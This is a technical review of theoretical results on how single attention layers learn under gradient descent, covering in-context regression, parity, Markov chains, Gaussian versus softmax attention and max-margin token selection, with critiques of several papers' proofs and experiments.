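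Li, Duan and Liang (2025), in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, extended the result to nonlinear functions, for which a lookup works equally well. The features must be well separated but need not be orthogonal. They fix the value weights so that attention averages the labels, and start the merged key–query matrix at zero. For a query with feature k, let aₖ be the total attention on matching examples. The expected loss is of order L²Δ²(1 − aₖ)², where L bounds the function's slope and Δ is the distance between features. With K features, aₖ starts near 1/K and rises towards 1, quickly at first and then slowly. Li and colleagues prove that the error comes close to zero in a polynomial number of steps.

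A lookup fails if the prompt has no matching example, so the proof requires prompts long enough to contain every feature. It allows each feature's frequency to differ from its expected value by up to δ, where δ is at least √(20K/n) for K features and n examples. Ten equally common features each have an expected frequency of 0.1, so δ must be below 0.1 to ensure that none is missing, which takes more than 20,000 examples. That number is an artefact of the proof, since 100 random examples would contain all ten features more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

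### Recovering a teacher model

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (ICLR 2026) covers several tasks with one theorem. A fixed "teacher" function generates the labels. For each of the n positions in the sequence, the teacher averages K tokens at specified positions, multiplies the average by a matrix V*, and applies the identity, a ReLU or a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Different choices of positions give a convolutional layer with average pooling, a graph convolution in which all nodes have the same number of neighbours, or regression on a few relevant tokens. The relevant positions are the same for every input, unlike in single-location regression, where the position of the informative token varies.

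The transformer that learns from this teacher has one softmax head. Its attention scores depend only on the positional encodings, which are orthogonal vectors, and its values depend only on the contents of the tokens. The value weights and the merged key–query weights both start at zero and train together by gradient descent on the population squared loss. The tokens are standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels may contain noise. If n is large enough compared with K and the number of rows of V*, the excess loss after T steps of size η is of the order of

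Kn⁴ / (ηT).

The theorem has a matching lower bound, so the loss falls at a rate of 1/T and no faster. The value matrix approaches V*, and the attention weights approach 1/K on the correct positions and zero elsewhere.

The rate follows from the softmax. Because the weights start at zero, the value matrix remains a multiple c of V* throughout training. All correct positions share one attention score, and all wrong positions share a lower one. Let g be the gap between the two scores after the usual scaling, and let u be the total attention on wrong positions. For a teacher without an activation function, the excess loss is proportional to

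((n − K)/K) · (1 − c(1 − u))² + c²u².

Late in training, c has adjusted to make the first term negligible, which leaves a loss proportional to u². Since u is proportional to e⁻ᵍ, the slope of the loss with respect to g is proportional to e⁻²ᵍ. Gradient descent increases the gap g at that rate, so e²ᵍ grows in proportion to T, and u² shrinks like 1/T. A perfect match to the teacher would require g to be infinite.

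The number of steps needed to reach a given total loss grows like n^6.5, where n is the sequence length, so doubling the length requires about 90 times as many steps. This is partly because the largest step size that the theorem permits shrinks like n^(−5/2), and partly because the loss adds up the errors at all n positions.

The trained layer depends much less on its training distribution than the linear-attention model above, because its weights approximate the teacher and are unaffected by the spread of the inputs. For any inputs and labels with bounded second moments, the paper proves that the layer's loss exceeds the teacher's by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. In experiments with 20 or 36 tokens, logarithmic plots of the training loss had slopes close to −1. For exponentially distributed test inputs, the slopes of the excess loss were about −0.5.

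When the inputs are not Gaussian, the transformer can learn the wrong attention for some patches, as happened in a test on images of handwritten digits. The teacher was the first layer of a small convolutional network, which averaged groups of nine patches out of 81. The transformer's value matrix reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's, but its attention was wrong for the first and last nine patches. Those patches are almost entirely black background, so averaging the wrong ones does not increase the loss, and gradient descent does not correct the error.

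A layer that attends by position alone cannot represent any rule that depends on content, such as "attend to the word after the name". But the simplification fits the tasks in the theorem. When the researchers trained a layer in which positions and contents could interact freely, the only weights that changed much were those kept in the simplified model.

### A gradient step for logistic regression

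*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* studies a task for which the best attention weights are finite, and the rate is linear. The prompt contains n points xᵢ with labels yᵢ = ±1, which record the side of an unknown plane on which each point lies. A final column contains a guess θ for the direction perpendicular to the plane. The layer has to improve the guess, and its training target is one step of ordinary gradient descent on the loss

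ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σ exp(−θ·zᵢ), where zᵢ now means yᵢxᵢ.

The gradient of ℓ is −(1/n) Σ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ), so a step of size α adds (α/n) Σ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) to the guess. Now suppose that attention gives the i-th example the score −C₂θ·zᵢ and that the value weights multiply each zᵢ by C₁. The layer then adds

C₁ · Σ zᵢ exp(−C₂θ·zᵢ) / Σ exp(−C₂θ·zᵢ).

When C₂ = 1, the numerator is proportional to the gradient step, and the denominator is n times the loss ℓ(θ). The layer therefore takes a step of normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the current loss.

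Training starts with all weights at zero and uses the population squared error. The points are Gaussian with variance σ² in each of d directions, and both θ and the true direction are uniformly random. From this start, every weight outside the two blocks that C₁ and C₂ multiply stays at zero, so two numbers describe the whole of training. They remain in a bounded region that contains a single local minimum, within a distance of order 1/d of

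C₁ = αe^(σ²/2), C₂ = 1.

The factor e^(σ²/2) is the typical value of ℓ(θ), so C₁ undoes the normalisation on average. It cannot do so for every prompt, because ℓ(θ) varies between prompts and the layer cannot multiply by it. This mismatch causes the loss that remains at the optimum.

The paper proves a PL inequality for the two-number problem, although the loss is not convex. Each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − ημ/d, where μ depends only on α and σ, so convergence is linear. Unlike in the teacher-model problem, no score has to grow without limit, because the best attention is a weighted average over all the examples. However, the theorem requires n to be at least of order d² and η at most of order 1/n, so the number of steps the bound needs for a fixed reduction in loss grows at least like d³.

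The paper suggests that the difference between target and result is a sign that transformers may discover their own algorithms. A simpler explanation is that the softmax always divides by a sum, so a normalised step is the closest this layer can get to an ordinary one. The normalisation is still useful, because applying the trained layer L times carries out L steps, and the guess approaches the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. For a broad family of input distributions that includes the Gaussian, uniform and Laplace, the error in direction is at most of order log(n)/(αL) + d/n, up to a logarithmic factor in the second term.

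### Even pairs, parity and intermediate steps

Two tasks on strings of the letters a and b show a limit of what one layer can do. In "even pairs", the model has to decide whether the substrings ab and ba together occur an even number of times. In "parity check", it has to decide whether the number of b's is even. Even pairs only requires comparing the first letter with the last, although it sounds like the harder task. Each ab or ba switches the letter, and an even number of switches leads back to the starting letter. For example, aabba has one ab and one ba, so it begins and ends with a.

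In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) analyse a softmax attention layer in which the last letter supplies the query. A vector u turns the attended tokens into one number, whose sign is the prediction. Each combination of letter and position has its own orthogonal embedding. Both u and the merged key–query matrix start at zero and are trained with logistic loss on every string up to a maximum length, so low training loss here implies a correct rule for those strings.

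Training has two phases. A one-letter string always begins and ends with the same letter, so u first learns from these strings to give tokens in position 1 a positive score. Attention can then reduce the loss by moving towards the first token when it matches the last letter and away from it when it does not. In strings where they don't match, the output comes to depend on the later tokens, whose scores turn negative, most strongly in position 2. By the end of the first phase, the attention outputs of the two classes are linearly separable. Huang and colleagues then divide the step size for the key–query weights by λ, the same factor by which they divide the attention scores. In the second phase, attention hardly changes, while u grows logarithmically and turns towards the direction with the widest margin.

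The paper's abstract gives a rate of 1/t, but the theorem proves only a bound proportional to 1/(η√t), and only up to a time T of order λ^(2/3)/η for a given maximum string length. The bound as printed does not support the paper's conclusion that a large λ makes the final loss arbitrarily small. At time T the bound is proportional to 1/(√η λ^(1/3)), which cannot fall below a constant because the theorem also requires η to be at most of order λ^(−2/3). In the experiments, however, which used λ = 2 and strings of up to six letters, the loss fell quickly towards zero.

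No choice of weights lets the same layer compute parity in one pass. For a given last letter, the output has the same sign as a sum with a separate term for each position's letter. In three-letter strings with the last letter fixed, the correct parity is the same when the first two letters are aa or bb, and the opposite when they are ab or ba. But the sums for aa and bb add up to the same total as the sums for ab and ba, because both pairs use the same terms. So the first two sums cannot both be positive while the other two are both negative, or the reverse.

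Repeated passes solve the problem. Huang and colleagues take the layer trained on even pairs and apply it as follows:

1. Compare the first and last letters of the string.
2. Append a if they are equal and b if they differ.
3. Delete the first letter and repeat, until the number of passes is one less than the length of the original string.

The final letter is a if the number of b's is even. For abb, the first pass compares a with b, appends b and leaves bbb. The second pass compares b with b and appends a, which is correct because abb has two b's. The layer can therefore compute parity without new training if a procedure breaks the task into comparisons it has already learned.

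Huang and colleagues also train a layer directly on the intermediate steps. The training data supply the correct letter at every step, and the model keeps the whole string instead of deleting letters. In experiments, the gradient vanished when they trained on these steps alone. Attention is uniform when all weights start at zero, and across all strings, each letter in each position occurs equally often with either answer, so the gradient for u is zero. The gradient for the key–query weights is also zero because it is proportional to u, which makes the all-zero start an exact stationary point. Adding shorter strings with even-pairs labels lets training leave this point, because the one-letter strings make the gradient for u nonzero. Training then goes through the same two phases as before.

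The assumptions of the five kinds of guarantee compare as follows.

| Task | Data | Attention and trained weights | Start | Proved convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context linear regression | Gaussian inputs, new w in each prompt | linear; value and merged key–query weights | small, some blocks zero | exponential in training time |
| In-context regression by lookup | separated features, all present in the prompt | softmax; merged key–query weights only | zero | small error in polynomially many steps |
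| Teacher model | Gaussian tokens, fixed relevant positions | softmax on positions only; value and merged key–query weights | zero | exactly of order 1/T |
| In-context logistic regression | Gaussian inputs, n at least of order d² | softmax; value and merged key–query weights | zero | linear rate to a nonzero loss |
| Even pairs | every string up to a maximum length | softmax; merged key–query weights and u | zero | bound of order 1/√t, up to a finite time |

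### Zero loss without the general rule

Even unlimited data may fit more than one rule, and gradient descent may then learn a narrower rule than the intended one. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies sentences in which a trigger word is followed by an output word. The trigger appears again at the end of the sentence, and the model has to predict the output word. The intended rule is to copy whatever followed the trigger earlier, and it should work for any word. Each token's vector encodes the preceding word as well as its own, so one attention layer is enough.

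For their main theorem, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang build this rule into a layer with linear attention. They fix the value weights at the identity and let the key–query matrix contain only one trainable number λ per trigger, which sets how strongly the layer attends to words that follow the trigger. If the trigger and its output word occur together C times in the sentence and the vocabulary has N words, the probability of the correct answer is

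e^(Cλ) / (e^(Cλ) + N − 1).

The loss is then at most (N − 1)e^(−λ). Training uses a normalised gradient, so every step has the same length, λ grows steadily from zero, and the loss falls exponentially. With ordinary gradient descent on the same formula, the steps would shrink along with the loss, and the loss would fall only like 1/t. The trained layer also copies words that were never the answer in training, because λ does not depend on the output word.

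That success does not extend to learning the whole key–query matrix by gradient descent. The same paper constructs an example with one trigger and two output words, keeps the value weights fixed and trains the matrix from zero. The cosine similarity between the trained matrix and the intended one tends to 2/√12, or about 0.58, instead of 1. This theorem alone does not prove that the model generalises poorly, because matrices pointing in other directions might also implement the rule.

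The experiments are stronger evidence. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang trained 13 variants of the model with 60 words, five triggers and four output words. Only the six variants with all their matrices in the restricted form performed as well on new output words as on the four familiar ones. Two of those six are weak evidence, because they combined softmax attention with fixed value weights and could not reach zero loss on familiar words either. Five of the other seven variants reached zero loss in the noiseless task, but none generalised to new output words. One of these had only its key–query matrix unrestricted. When all the matrices were unrestricted, the loss on new output words rose during training, probably because these words appeared in the training sentences only as filler, so training kept lowering their probability as answers.

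### Markov chains and the NP-hardness claim

A single layer may also be unable to represent a good solution, or the solution may be hard to compute. Ding and colleagues examine both possibilities for in-context learning of Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for each state depend on the one before. Each example in the prompt is a chain of d + 1 states, each 0 or 1, and all chains in a prompt share the same transition probabilities. The model is given the first d states of another chain and must predict the last. It uses one layer of linear attention, with the same formula as in linear regression, ŷ = bᵀGAx_q.

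The loss is not convex in b and A, but the prediction depends only on sums of products of their entries. Ding and colleagues replace these sums with free variables X. The loss is strictly convex in X, so it has a unique minimizer X*, for which they give a formula. The minimum loss over X is never higher than the best loss of the actual layer. It may be lower, because most values of X do not correspond to any b and A.

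For chains of two states, the paper gives explicit weights for a global minimum. In its numerical example with three states, no weights of this layer can reach the minimum over X. To reach it, the first six entries of X* would have to be the coefficients of a product of two linear expressions in three variables. The symmetric matrix of such a product has determinant zero, but the published values give a determinant of about 0.26.

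The theorem on computational hardness states that finding b and A that exactly reproduce a given X* is NP-hard as d grows, which would mean that no known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time. This problem is narrower than training, and the theorem does not state that gradient descent is slow, that minimising the original loss is NP-hard, or that approximate solutions are hard to find.

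The proof does not establish even the narrower statement. It encodes an NP-complete problem about separating two sets of points with two planes in a broader family of problems, where the coefficients of the equations can be chosen freely. In the actual recovery problem the coefficients are fixed, and a problem can be easy even if it belongs to a family that is hard in general.

Bilinear problems are NP-hard in general, but an algorithm can solve this special case in polynomial time, either finding the weights or showing that none exist. Each column of A gives one group of equations, which requires a quadratic expression to equal the product of two linear ones, with b as one of the factors. Such a factorisation is unique up to order and scale, so any nonzero group leaves at most two candidates for b, up to scale. Once b is known, the remaining equations are linear in A. The evidence against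 the single layer is therefore its limited capacity, not NP-hardness.

In an experiment with ten example chains per prompt and three possible states, Ding and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 0.55 with one layer to 0.98 with three. The chains must have been almost deterministic for 0.98 to be possible. The comparison doesn't show whether the single layer's accuracy was low because of its limited capacity or because training missed its best weights.

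## Can the query and key weights alone fit the data?

Training only the value weights can fit every label in a large enough model, but it leaves the attention pattern unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore also freeze the value weights and train only the query weights, reasoning that if the loss still reaches zero, attention has extracted the relations between tokens. They leave out the key weights because the query and key gradients have the same form.

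With softmax attention, the query and key weights can fit only labels within a range that the frozen value weights determine. An unnormalised Gaussian kernel has a different range, which explains most of the contrast that Song and colleagues draw between softmax and Gaussian attention.

### Two guarantees for the query weights

Gaussian attention replaces the softmax with a function of distance. The weight that token i gives to token j is

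S_ij = exp(−‖query_i − key_j‖² / (2√d)).

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights in a row need not add up to 1.

Theorem 3 of Song and colleagues uses the same dataset and squared loss as their first two theorems. Each head computes n² scores for each of the N sequences. The theorem requires that small changes to the head's query weights can move all Nn² scores independently. Formally, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to these weights must have full row rank, so that its smallest singular value δ is positive. If the initial error is also small enough, the loss under Gaussian attention satisfies

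f_t ≤ (1 − ηγ)ᵗ f₀

for some γ > 0, which is a linear rate to zero. For softmax attention, Song and colleagues assume that the query weights stay bounded and prove only that

f_t ≤ f₀ − η′ (‖∇f₀‖² + … + ‖∇f_{t−1}‖²).

This guarantees only that the gradients shrink to zero, as they do on any smooth loss with a suitable step size. It is not evidence that softmax attention fails. That part of the comparison depends on a counterexample.

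The Gaussian proof works through the scores. Let p_j = x_j W_V W_O, the number that token j contributes to an output when it receives a weight of 1, and let r_i be the error on token i. For one head, the derivative of the loss with respect to score (i, j) is

r_i S_ij p_j.

The kernel weights are always positive, so if no p_j is zero, the derivative is zero only when the error is zero. Full row rank then ensures that a nonzero derivative produces a nonzero gradient for the query weights. This gives a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality near initialization, and an induction like the one for Theorem 2 shows that the weights stay in that region.

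### Size and starting point

A head's query matrix has Dd entries, so full row rank is possible only if

Dd ≥ Nn².

For 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens, Nn² is 10 million. With D = 12,500, the smallest embedding dimension that Theorem 1 allows for eight heads, the query vectors would need at least 800 entries. A conference presentation by Song and colleagues gives the condition as HD > Nn, which does not ensure that the query vectors are that long.

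The rank requirement also means that d must be at least n, because a token's n scores depend on the query weights only through its query vector, which has d entries. The original transformer's dimensions, D = 512 and d = 64, therefore allow at most eight sequences of 64 tokens. Also, no token vector may occur twice in the dataset. If it occurs in two sequences, its score with itself is the same function of the weights in both, so two rows of the derivative matrix are equal. Positional encodings don't prevent this when two sequences have the same token in the same position, such as two film reviews that both begin with "The".

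The condition on the initial error is

[ n‖X‖⁵ (q_h + k_h) · E · v‖W_O‖ ] / [ m² · min(δ, q_h) ] × ‖r₀‖ ≤ 1/8,

where E = exp(9/4 · ‖X‖²(q_h² + k_h²)), m is the smallest absolute value of any p_j, and the other symbols are as in Theorem 2. Song and colleagues suggest meeting it with a large W_O and small value weights. That worked for Theorem 2 but does not work here. Making W_O ten times larger and the frozen W_V ten times smaller changes neither v‖W_O‖ nor m nor the outputs. Making their product larger does not help either, since the initial outputs grow with it.

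The model must therefore start with outputs very close to the labels, so Theorem 3, unlike Theorem 1, does not cover arbitrary labels. No theorem could cover them for a single Gaussian head, because if every p_j is positive, every output is also positive and the head cannot fit a negative label.

The guaranteed rate, as stated, is also extremely slow. It contains the square of a lower bound on the kernel weights, and that bound is e^(−450,000) for the 1,000 sequences above, with unit-length tokens and q_h = k_h = 1. The bound is this small because the last step of the proof is loose, replacing the lengths of two tokens with the norm of the whole dataset. Without that step, the bound for d = 800 would be about 0.89.

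### The two-token counterexample

Song and colleagues use one head, one sequence of two tokens and D = d = 2 for their counterexample. The weights are

X = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], W_V = [[2a, a], [a, 2a]], W_O = (1/a, 1/a).

Multiplying these out gives X W_V W_O = (3, 3), so both tokens have p_j = 3. If a token puts weight s on the first token and 1 − s on the second, its output is 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3. This holds for every softmax attention matrix, so the loss is constant in both the query and key weights, and training both would not help. With labels 1 and 2, for example, the loss is ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5 for all query and key weights.

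Song and colleagues infer from the zero gradient and nonzero loss that the starting weights are not a global optimum, and their conference abstract refers to "suboptimal local solutions". But by this calculation from their own numbers, every query matrix gives the same loss, so each is a global minimum of the problem that gradient descent was given. Only different value weights could lower the loss. This differs from a trap in which a better attention pattern exists but training misses it.

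The gradient here is exactly zero even when attention is uniform, so softmax saturation is not the cause, although Song and colleagues, in their presentation, attribute the difference between the kernels to vanishing gradients. The PL inequality fails only if f_min is set to zero. If f_min is the true minimum, both sides are zero everywhere and the inequality holds trivially.

The labels in the example must also satisfy the theorem's starting condition. No choice of query and key weights changes the softmax output, so the labels have to be close to 3. For the example's matrices, the condition allows an error vector of length at most about 0.01, so the unavoidable loss is at most about 0.00005. Labels 1 and 2 make the flat loss easier to see, but they are far outside the theorem's assumptions.

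Gaussian attention can fit labels 1 and 2 with the same value weights. Each token's output is 3(S_i1 + S_i2). Moving a query far from both keys brings this output close to 0, and placing it on a key makes the output at least 3, so the output can match any label between 0 and 3. It cannot exceed 6, so it cannot match a label of 7.

### Which labels softmax attention can fit

The general limitation is that a softmax head outputs a weighted average, so its output lies between the smallest and largest p_j in the sequence. With several heads, the lower and upper limits each add up. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, described the same restriction for vectors, where each output lies in the convex hull of the value vectors. A head therefore cannot easily output nothing, as *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points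 out, unless the relevant values are zero. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) likewise notes that weights with a fixed sum cannot all shrink at once, even when no token is relevant.

Suppose the tokens of a sequence have p_j = 1, 2 and 4, and one label is 5. The loss from that label is always more than ½. Gradient descent can approach ½ only by putting nearly all the attention on the third token, which requires ever larger scores. The query weights would then grow without bound, but the softmax half of Theorem 3 assumes that they stay bounded.

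Labels inside the range are much less troublesome. For softmax attention with one head, the derivative of the loss with respect to score (i, j) is

r_i S_ij (p_j − o_i),

where o_i is the output for token i. Under the theorem's rank condition, the gradient for the query weights is zero only if each token either has zero error or belongs to a sequence in which every p_j is the same. Softmax scores are linear in the query weights, so the rank condition holds throughout training if it holds at the start, and some query matrix produces any desired table of scores. If every label lies strictly inside its range, zero loss is therefore attainable, and no finite stationary point has a higher loss.

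The inductive argument for the Gaussian kernel then shows that gradient descent also converges at a linear rate for softmax attention, if the initial error is small enough relative to the spread of the values. This result follows from Song and colleagues' gradient formula, though they do not state it. Their counterexample falls in the exceptional case where all values in a sequence are equal.

Gaussian attention can also get stuck in a spurious local minimum. Suppose two keys are ten units apart, with p₁ = 3 and p₂ = 1, and a token with label 2 has a query that starts near the second key. The output near that key peaks at about 1, so any small move away from the peak lowers the output and raises the loss. The query settles there with a loss of about ½, although a position about 1.07 units from the first key would give zero loss. This does not contradict Theorem 3, because δ is zero at that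 point, but it shows that the theorem's favourable result for the Gaussian kernel is only local. Softmax attention with the same values has no such minimum, because the only stationary point of its loss is where equal weights give the correct output of 2.

### Kernel shape and normalisation

The two forms of attention differ in how they compare a query with a key and in whether they divide by the row sum. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Skyformer*, connect them through the identity

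exp(query·key/√d) = exp(‖query‖²/(2√d)) · exp(−‖query − key‖²/(2√d)) · exp(‖key‖²/(2√d)).

The softmax divides each row by its sum, which cancels the first factor. If all keys have the same length, the last factor cancels too, and softmax attention is exactly the Gaussian kernel divided by its row sums. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses this equivalence for queries and keys of unit length.

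Dividing the Gaussian weights by their row sums would make the output of the two-token example 3 again. Conversely, removing the division from the softmax would let it fit labels 1 and 2, because 3(e^c + e^c′) can take any positive value. The counterexample thus separates normalised attention from unnormalised attention, whatever the shape of the kernel. (Chen and colleagues do describe Gaussian attention as automatically normalised, but they mean that the query and key factors scale each weight down.)

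Later experiments changed the softmax's exponential and normalisation in language models. In a model with 300 million parameters, *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) found that several other kinds of normalisation worked as well as the softmax, but replacing the exponential with a ReLU-based kernel made performance much worse. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) removed the normalisation and replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which keeps each weight below 1. Validation loss was comparable, and the models no longer developed attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

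Normalisation may also be useful. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), softmax attention trained on in-context classification closely approximated a step of kernel gradient descent, with a step size that adapts to the examples in the prompt. None of these experiments trained the query weights alone, so they do not test Theorem 3, but they give little reason to think that normalisation generally hinders training.

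### The experiments on film reviews and Pathfinder

Song and colleagues compared the kernels on two classification tasks, using a set-up from Chen and colleagues. One task was to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb dataset. The other, Pathfinder, was to tell whether a path connects two points in an image. The model had two layers, an embedding dimension of 64, a hidden dimension of 128 and two heads, and it averaged over tokens after the last layer. They trained it ten times with each kernel, using stochastic gradient descent for the reviews and the Adam optimiser for Pathfinder.

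Gaussian attention converged faster and reached higher test accuracy on both tasks. On Pathfinder, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5, softmax attention's accuracy varied more between runs. Its worst run ended at about 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the Gaussian kernel.

Song and colleagues consider these results consistent with the earlier ones from *Skyformer*. The two sets of results agree on Pathfinder but not on the reviews, where Chen and colleagues found softmax attention slightly more accurate. Chen and colleagues' figures are averages over three runs.

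| Task | Softmax accuracy (%) | Gaussian accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 61.95 | 60.22 |
| Nested list operations | 38.37 | 38.78 |
| Document retrieval | 80.69 | 81.77 |
| Pathfinder | 65.26 | 70.73 |
| Image classification | 40.57 | 41.29 |

Except on Pathfinder, the kernels differ by less than two percentage points, and the same kernel is not always ahead. Amazon Science therefore claims faster convergence only in "some specific settings".

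These experiments illustrate the concern behind Theorem 3 but don't test it. The theorem covers training loss in one layer with frozen value weights, whereas the experiments measured test performance in two layers whose value weights were also trained. The models were also far too small for the theorem to apply. With D = 64 and d = 128, Dd is 8,192, which is less than n² for a single text of 91 tokens. Both kernels used the same learning rate, but unnormalised weights can produce much larger outputs and gradients, so the effective step size may explain part of the speed difference. A direct test would train only the query weights in a sufficiently large layer, tune the learning rate for each kernel, and include a normalised Gaussian kernel as a third condition.

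Song and colleagues also plotted the loss around trained models. They trained with softmax attention for 8,000 steps, then for 500 more with either softmax or Gaussian attention. They computed the loss on a 50 by 50 grid, moving the first layer's query weights along one direction and its key weights along another. The softmax surface looked more rugged, which they interpret as a sign of more local optima. But a dip in this two-dimensional slice need not be a local minimum of the full loss, because the loss may fall in one of the thousands of directions the slice leaves out. The flatter Gaussian surface is also hard to interpret, because Gaussian attention becomes insensitive to its query weights when queries are far from all keys.

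## Can attention settle on the wrong token?

With fixed value weights, a softmax head can match any label strictly inside the range of its tokens' values using finite query weights. For a label outside that range, the head does best by putting all its attention on one token, so the query weights grow without limit. The same happens in classification, because the usual losses keep falling as the output moves further towards the correct side. The direction in which the weights grow determines which token is selected. In some directions, that token is better than its close competitors but not the best overall, and training that has gone far enough in such a direction continues in that direction.

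Davoud Tarzanagh and co-authors developed this theory in two papers from 2023. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* covers a single trainable query vector, and *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* covers the full key–query weights.

### How growing weights select a token

Suppose each sequence has a label Y of 1 or −1, and a fixed vector v turns every token x_t into a number v·x_t. Call γ_t = Y v·x_t the token's value. (The papers call it the token's score, but it has nothing to do with the attention scores inside the softmax.) The trainable query vector p gives a token with key k_t the attention score p·k_t. If s_t is the resulting softmax weight, the output multiplied by the label is

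o = Σ s_t γ_t.

The loss is the average of ℓ(o) over the sequences, where ℓ is a smooth decreasing function such as the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵒ). Since o is a weighted average of the token values, the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the token with the largest value, called the optimal token.

Now suppose p has length R, and the optimal token's attention score exceeds every other by at least mR. The total weight on the other tokens is then roughly e^(−mR) or less. When R is large, the direction with the largest m therefore gives the lowest loss. Finding this direction is a support vector machine (SVM) problem:

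minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_α − k_t) ≥ 1 for every token t ≠ α in every sequence,

where α is the token to select in each sequence. An ordinary SVM separates two classes of examples by the widest possible margin, whereas this one separates one token from the rest of its sequence.

The globally optimal direction is the solution that selects the optimal token in every sequence. If it exists and every sequence has only one optimal token, the lowest-loss vector of length at most R approaches this direction as R grows. This holds even for the linear loss ℓ(o) = −o, because the exponential comes from the softmax rather than the loss. In the version with a full key–query matrix, a solution exists for almost all datasets if the token dimension D is at least the number of sequences N and at least n − 1, where n is the number of tokens per sequence.

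This result compares all vectors of a given length. Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current position, which may not lead toward the best of those vectors.

### Locally optimal directions

The SVM problem can also be posed for other choices of α. At its solution, the neighbours of α are the tokens whose attention scores are exactly 1 below its own, and all other tokens score lower still. If each chosen token has a higher value than all its neighbours, the chosen tokens are locally optimal and the solution is a locally optimal direction. A token that is not a neighbour may have a higher value than α, but as p grows in this direction, that token's weight shrinks exponentially faster than the neighbours' weights, so it soon has almost no effect on the gradient.

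Each locally optimal direction attracts a cone of starting points, made up of all vectors of length at least R whose cosine with that direction is at least 1 − μ. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* proves that suitable values of R and μ > 0 always exist. The cone contains no stationary point, and if gradient descent starts inside it with a small enough step size, the iterates grow without limit in norm and converge in direction to the locally optimal one. The theorem does not give the cone's width or its distance from the origin.

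### A trap in the plane

The simplest example in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* has one sequence of three tokens, here called A, B and C. The table gives their attention scores and weights when p = (R, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Attention score | Weight relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−0.1, 1) | 1 | −0.1R | e^(−1.1R) |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.9 | R | 1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | e^(−R) |

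A is the optimal token. The shortest p for which A leads both other tokens by at least 1 is (−0.1, 1)/1.01, so the globally optimal direction points almost straight up. The shortest p for B is (1, 0). With this p, B leads C by exactly 1 and A by 1.1, so C is B's only neighbour. Because B's value is higher than C's, (1, 0) is a locally optimal direction.

Gradient flow moves p at the rate

dp/dt = |ℓ′(o)| · Σ s_t s_u (γ_t − γ_u)(k_t − k_u),

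where the sum runs over pairs of tokens. At p = (R, 0) with R large, B has nearly all the weight, and two pairs matter:

- B and C contribute 0.9e^(−R) · (1, 0), which pushes p further along its present direction.
- A and B contribute 0.1e^(−1.1R) · (−1.1, 1), which pulls p towards A.

The pull is about 0.17e^(−0.1R) times the push, which is 0.06 at R = 10 and 0.001 at R = 50. The push makes p longer, which weakens the pull further. If p starts at (10, 0), its second coordinate rises by only about 0.54 however long training lasts, while its first grows without limit. The direction of p therefore tends to (1, 0), and the output tends to 0.9 instead of 1.

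With logistic loss, this error raises the limiting loss only slightly, from 0.313 to 0.341. A trap can be much worse, though. If B's value were 0.1 instead of 0.9, a start at (R, 0) would still lead to B for R above about 46, and the loss would tend to 0.644.

When gradient descent is trapped, the loss keeps falling, but towards a suboptimal limit. The gradient is never zero, so the trap is not a spurious local minimum in the usual sense. On a plot, the loss curve flattens and attention saturates on one token, just as in a successful run.

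Starting at p = 0 avoids this particular trap. The lead of A's attention score over B's changes at a rate proportional to

0.221 s_A s_B + (1.11 s_A − 0.99 s_B) s_C,

which is positive whenever A has at least as much weight as B. At zero the weights are equal, so A never falls behind. But a zero start is not safe in general. If A's key is (−0.1, 0.3) instead, the same calculation gives a negative rate at the start, because A's short key gives training little to gain by turning towards it. Gradient flow from zero then ends up selecting B.

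Raising C's value from 0 to 0.9 removes the trap. B and C now have equal values, so the push between them disappears, and the two remaining terms both pull p towards A. Every starting point leads to the globally optimal direction, but some take a long time. From (10, 0) with logistic loss, A takes about 940,000 units of time to gain as much weight as B. Over a short run, this slow recovery would be hard to distinguish from the permanent trap.

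### When convergence is global

The modified example is a case of a more general theorem, which assumes that within each sequence, all tokens except the optimal one have the same value. Moving p a little in the globally optimal direction then raises the optimal token's weight, and therefore the output, in every sequence. The gradient is therefore never zero, and *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* proves that the norm of p grows without limit under gradient descent from any starting point. If the dataset has only one sequence, the direction of p also converges to the globally optimal one.

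This guarantee can fail with just two sequences of two tokens each, because they can pull p in conflicting directions. Suppose the optimal token's key minus the other token's key is (1, 0) in one sequence and (−2, 1) in the other. The vector p = (1, 3) would select both optimal tokens. At p = (R, 0), however, the first sequence's contribution to the gradient is of order e^(−R), while the second's is of order e^(−2R). For large R, p therefore keeps growing along (1, 0), and attention in the second sequence stays on the wrong token. In an experiment of this size in the paper's appendix, two starting points led to two different directions.

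More generally, a second locally optimal direction rules out global convergence from every start, because gradient descent converges to that direction from some starts in its cone. Tarzanagh and colleagues therefore also look for favourable starts. One is to set all weights to zero, if the first gradient there ranks the optimal token above the others in every sequence. They prove that a long first step followed by ordinary gradient descent then reaches the globally optimal direction, provided that all later steps preserve a minimum margin. Much of the result depends on this last condition, since it excludes in advance the turn towards a worse token.

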